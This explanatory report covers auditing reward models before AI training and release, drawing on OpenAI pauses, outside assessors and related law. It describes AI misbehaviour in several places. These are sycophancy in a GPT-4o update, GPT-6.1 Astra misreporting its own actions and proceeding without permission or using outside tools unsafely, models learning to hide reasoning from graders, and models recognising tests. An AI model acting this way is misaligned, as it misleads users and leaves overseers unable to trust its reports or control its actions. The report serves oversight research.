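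The GPT-4o update would have started in the fifth row, because the concern was serious and the only evidence was the testers' impressions. The action in that row is a targeted sycophancy test before launch. If the test had confirmed the sycophancy, the update would have moved to the first or second row.

### What developers do now

Developers have begun to organise their evidence into *safety cases*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. An audit of the reward could support one claim in such an argument, for example that the reward does not favour helping with serious crimes. The evidence would be the score gaps, the compliance rate at each checkpoint and the audit method's detection rate on planted objectives.

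In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration because it doubts they can yet be as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

OpenAI's recommendations include cleaning training datasets with AI agents and manual review, and tuning graders to penalise models that exploit their tasks, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. These measures address reward hacking, but a dataset free of exploitable tasks could still train a reward model to favour flattery. The recommendations cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company.

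According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, several senior managers should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the training run. A developer should also be able to trace where it has used a misaligned model to generate data or grade answers. A record of such use would have been useful in the goblin case, where a habit could pass from one model's outputs into another's training data.

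Sometimes an audit should first check what a grader reads. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses a training error that let some graders see the chains of thought of several recent OpenAI models, meaning the step-by-step reasoning written before an answer. Rewarding such reasoning could teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts. OpenAI's analysis found no clear damage, and the reviewer mostly agreed with it. Anthropic had accidentally made the same kind of error. Before a training run, developers could look for this error by saving and reading a sample of exactly what each grader receives.

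The recent decisions to pause training or withhold a model mostly rested on other evidence:

| Decision | Main evidence or reason given | Reward audit among the reasons given? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdraws the GPT-4o update, April 2025 | The model's behaviour after release | No |
| OpenAI removes the reward behind the goblins, 2026 | Higher reward scores for outputs with creature words | Yes |
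| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning, August 2026 | Security, monitoring and the need for more evidence of alignment | No |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Poor results in alignment tests of the model | No |

OpenAI worked on its rewards during the August pause. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* mentions efforts to make reward models better at detecting and discouraging unsafe behaviour. But the two-week pause itself gave the company time to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring.

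*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview about GPT-6.1 Astra with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission or used outside tools when that might be unsafe. This fits the second row of the decision table, because the evidence came from tests of the policy. OpenAI hopes to do more reinforcement learning on the same base model. Auditing the reward before that run would be especially useful, because if the reward caused the regression, training on it again could bring the problems back.

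OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. The company also says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. These requirements create natural points for an audit, but good behaviour during training is evidence about the policy, and the reward could still have an unnoticed flaw.

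### Outside auditors and the law

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's assignment is the closest to a reward audit. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that a team of six will spend four months testing four claims, including that training did not incentivise subversion (covertly working against the developer's intentions). Apollo will publish a report on training incentives. METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with access to checkpoints and saved rollouts.

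This goes further than earlier outside testing. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, which also compared the model with some of its pre-release checkpoints. That assessment tested trained policies, whereas Apollo's new assignment is to find out what training rewarded. But the assignment concerns one suspected objective, so it wouldn't necessarily reveal that the same reward favours flattery or permissiveness.

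Assessors' access determines which methods they can use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's examples of access, which include checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, but not reward models or reward scores. Without reward scores, assessors can follow a behaviour from checkpoint to checkpoint, but they can't run Obj-Disco or measure the effect of a counterfactual edit. Source code might let them run a program-based grader themselves.

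Critics find the access too narrow. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators employee-like access in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

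A law that requires transparency or audits does not necessarily give an auditor this kind of access. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework explaining how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Publishing a framework doesn't let anyone outside the company query a reward model. A law that guaranteed this access would have to name reward signals, checkpoints and preference data, or entitle auditors to whatever they reasonably need. It would also have to require developers to keep these records for auditors. OpenAI's assessors have access by agreement, and the company links the programme to its commitments under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

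### Objections to making release depend on audits

One objection to these audits is their cost. In the earlier example, one round of Obj-Disco took about 9,000 judgements, so four audits of five rounds each would take about 180,000, or $180 at an assumed tenth of a cent per judgement. Larger models and longer transcripts would cost more, but developers already spend substantial amounts on safety. For example, Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation used by the models it covers.

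Finding enough time is harder. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after its predecessor, while Apollo's assessment takes four months, so a developer releasing models that quickly can't complete such an investigation before every release. It could instead investigate a reward that it intends to use for several models. Each release would then need only a short set of counterfactual and policy tests. The developer would do a longer investigation if the reward had changed or a test had failed.

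Developers may also object that preference data contain private conversations and trade secrets. Outside auditors can partly work around this by submitting counterfactual pairs and receiving only scores, which lets them learn a lot about the reward without seeing much of the data. But the scores don't identify the source of a bias, and in Anthropic's auditing game the only team that failed was the one without access to the training data.

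Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is one attempt at a compromise. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, but the agreement gives it no power to remove such obstacles. Former OpenAI safety researchers still argue, according to thezvi, that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to keep things hidden.

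A clean audit can also create false confidence. Suppose 30% of rewards contain a serious hidden objective, and a single audit detects one 58.8% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After one clean audit, the chance of a serious objective is still 15%. Four independent clean audits would reduce it to about 1%. But if the proposer can never recognise a fifth of these objectives, and the overall detection rate is the same, four clean audits leave a chance of about 8%. Further audits with the same proposer would hardly lower it. (The 30% and the one-fifth are invented.)

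Tests of the policy can also miss failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long-running tasks failed in ways the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI noticed this during limited internal use, paused access and built new evaluations from the failures. A clean audit should therefore be one of several conditions for release, along with a limited rollout and a tested way to restore the previous version.

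Audits could also lose their value once developers train models to pass them. A model trained until it passes a sycophancy test may stop flattering users, or it may learn to recognise the test. OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment evaluations.

One good reason to audit the reward model as well as the policy is that an ordinary reward model gives the same text the same score whether the request comes from a training run or an auditor, so it can't behave better during an audit. But if developers train a reward model on particular counterfactual pairs, its results on similar pairs will no longer show how it treats other examples of the same bias. Developers should therefore use one set of tests to guide repairs and a different set, written by people who don't train the model, to inform the release decision. Once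 a failure in the second set has led to more training, they need new tests for the next decision.
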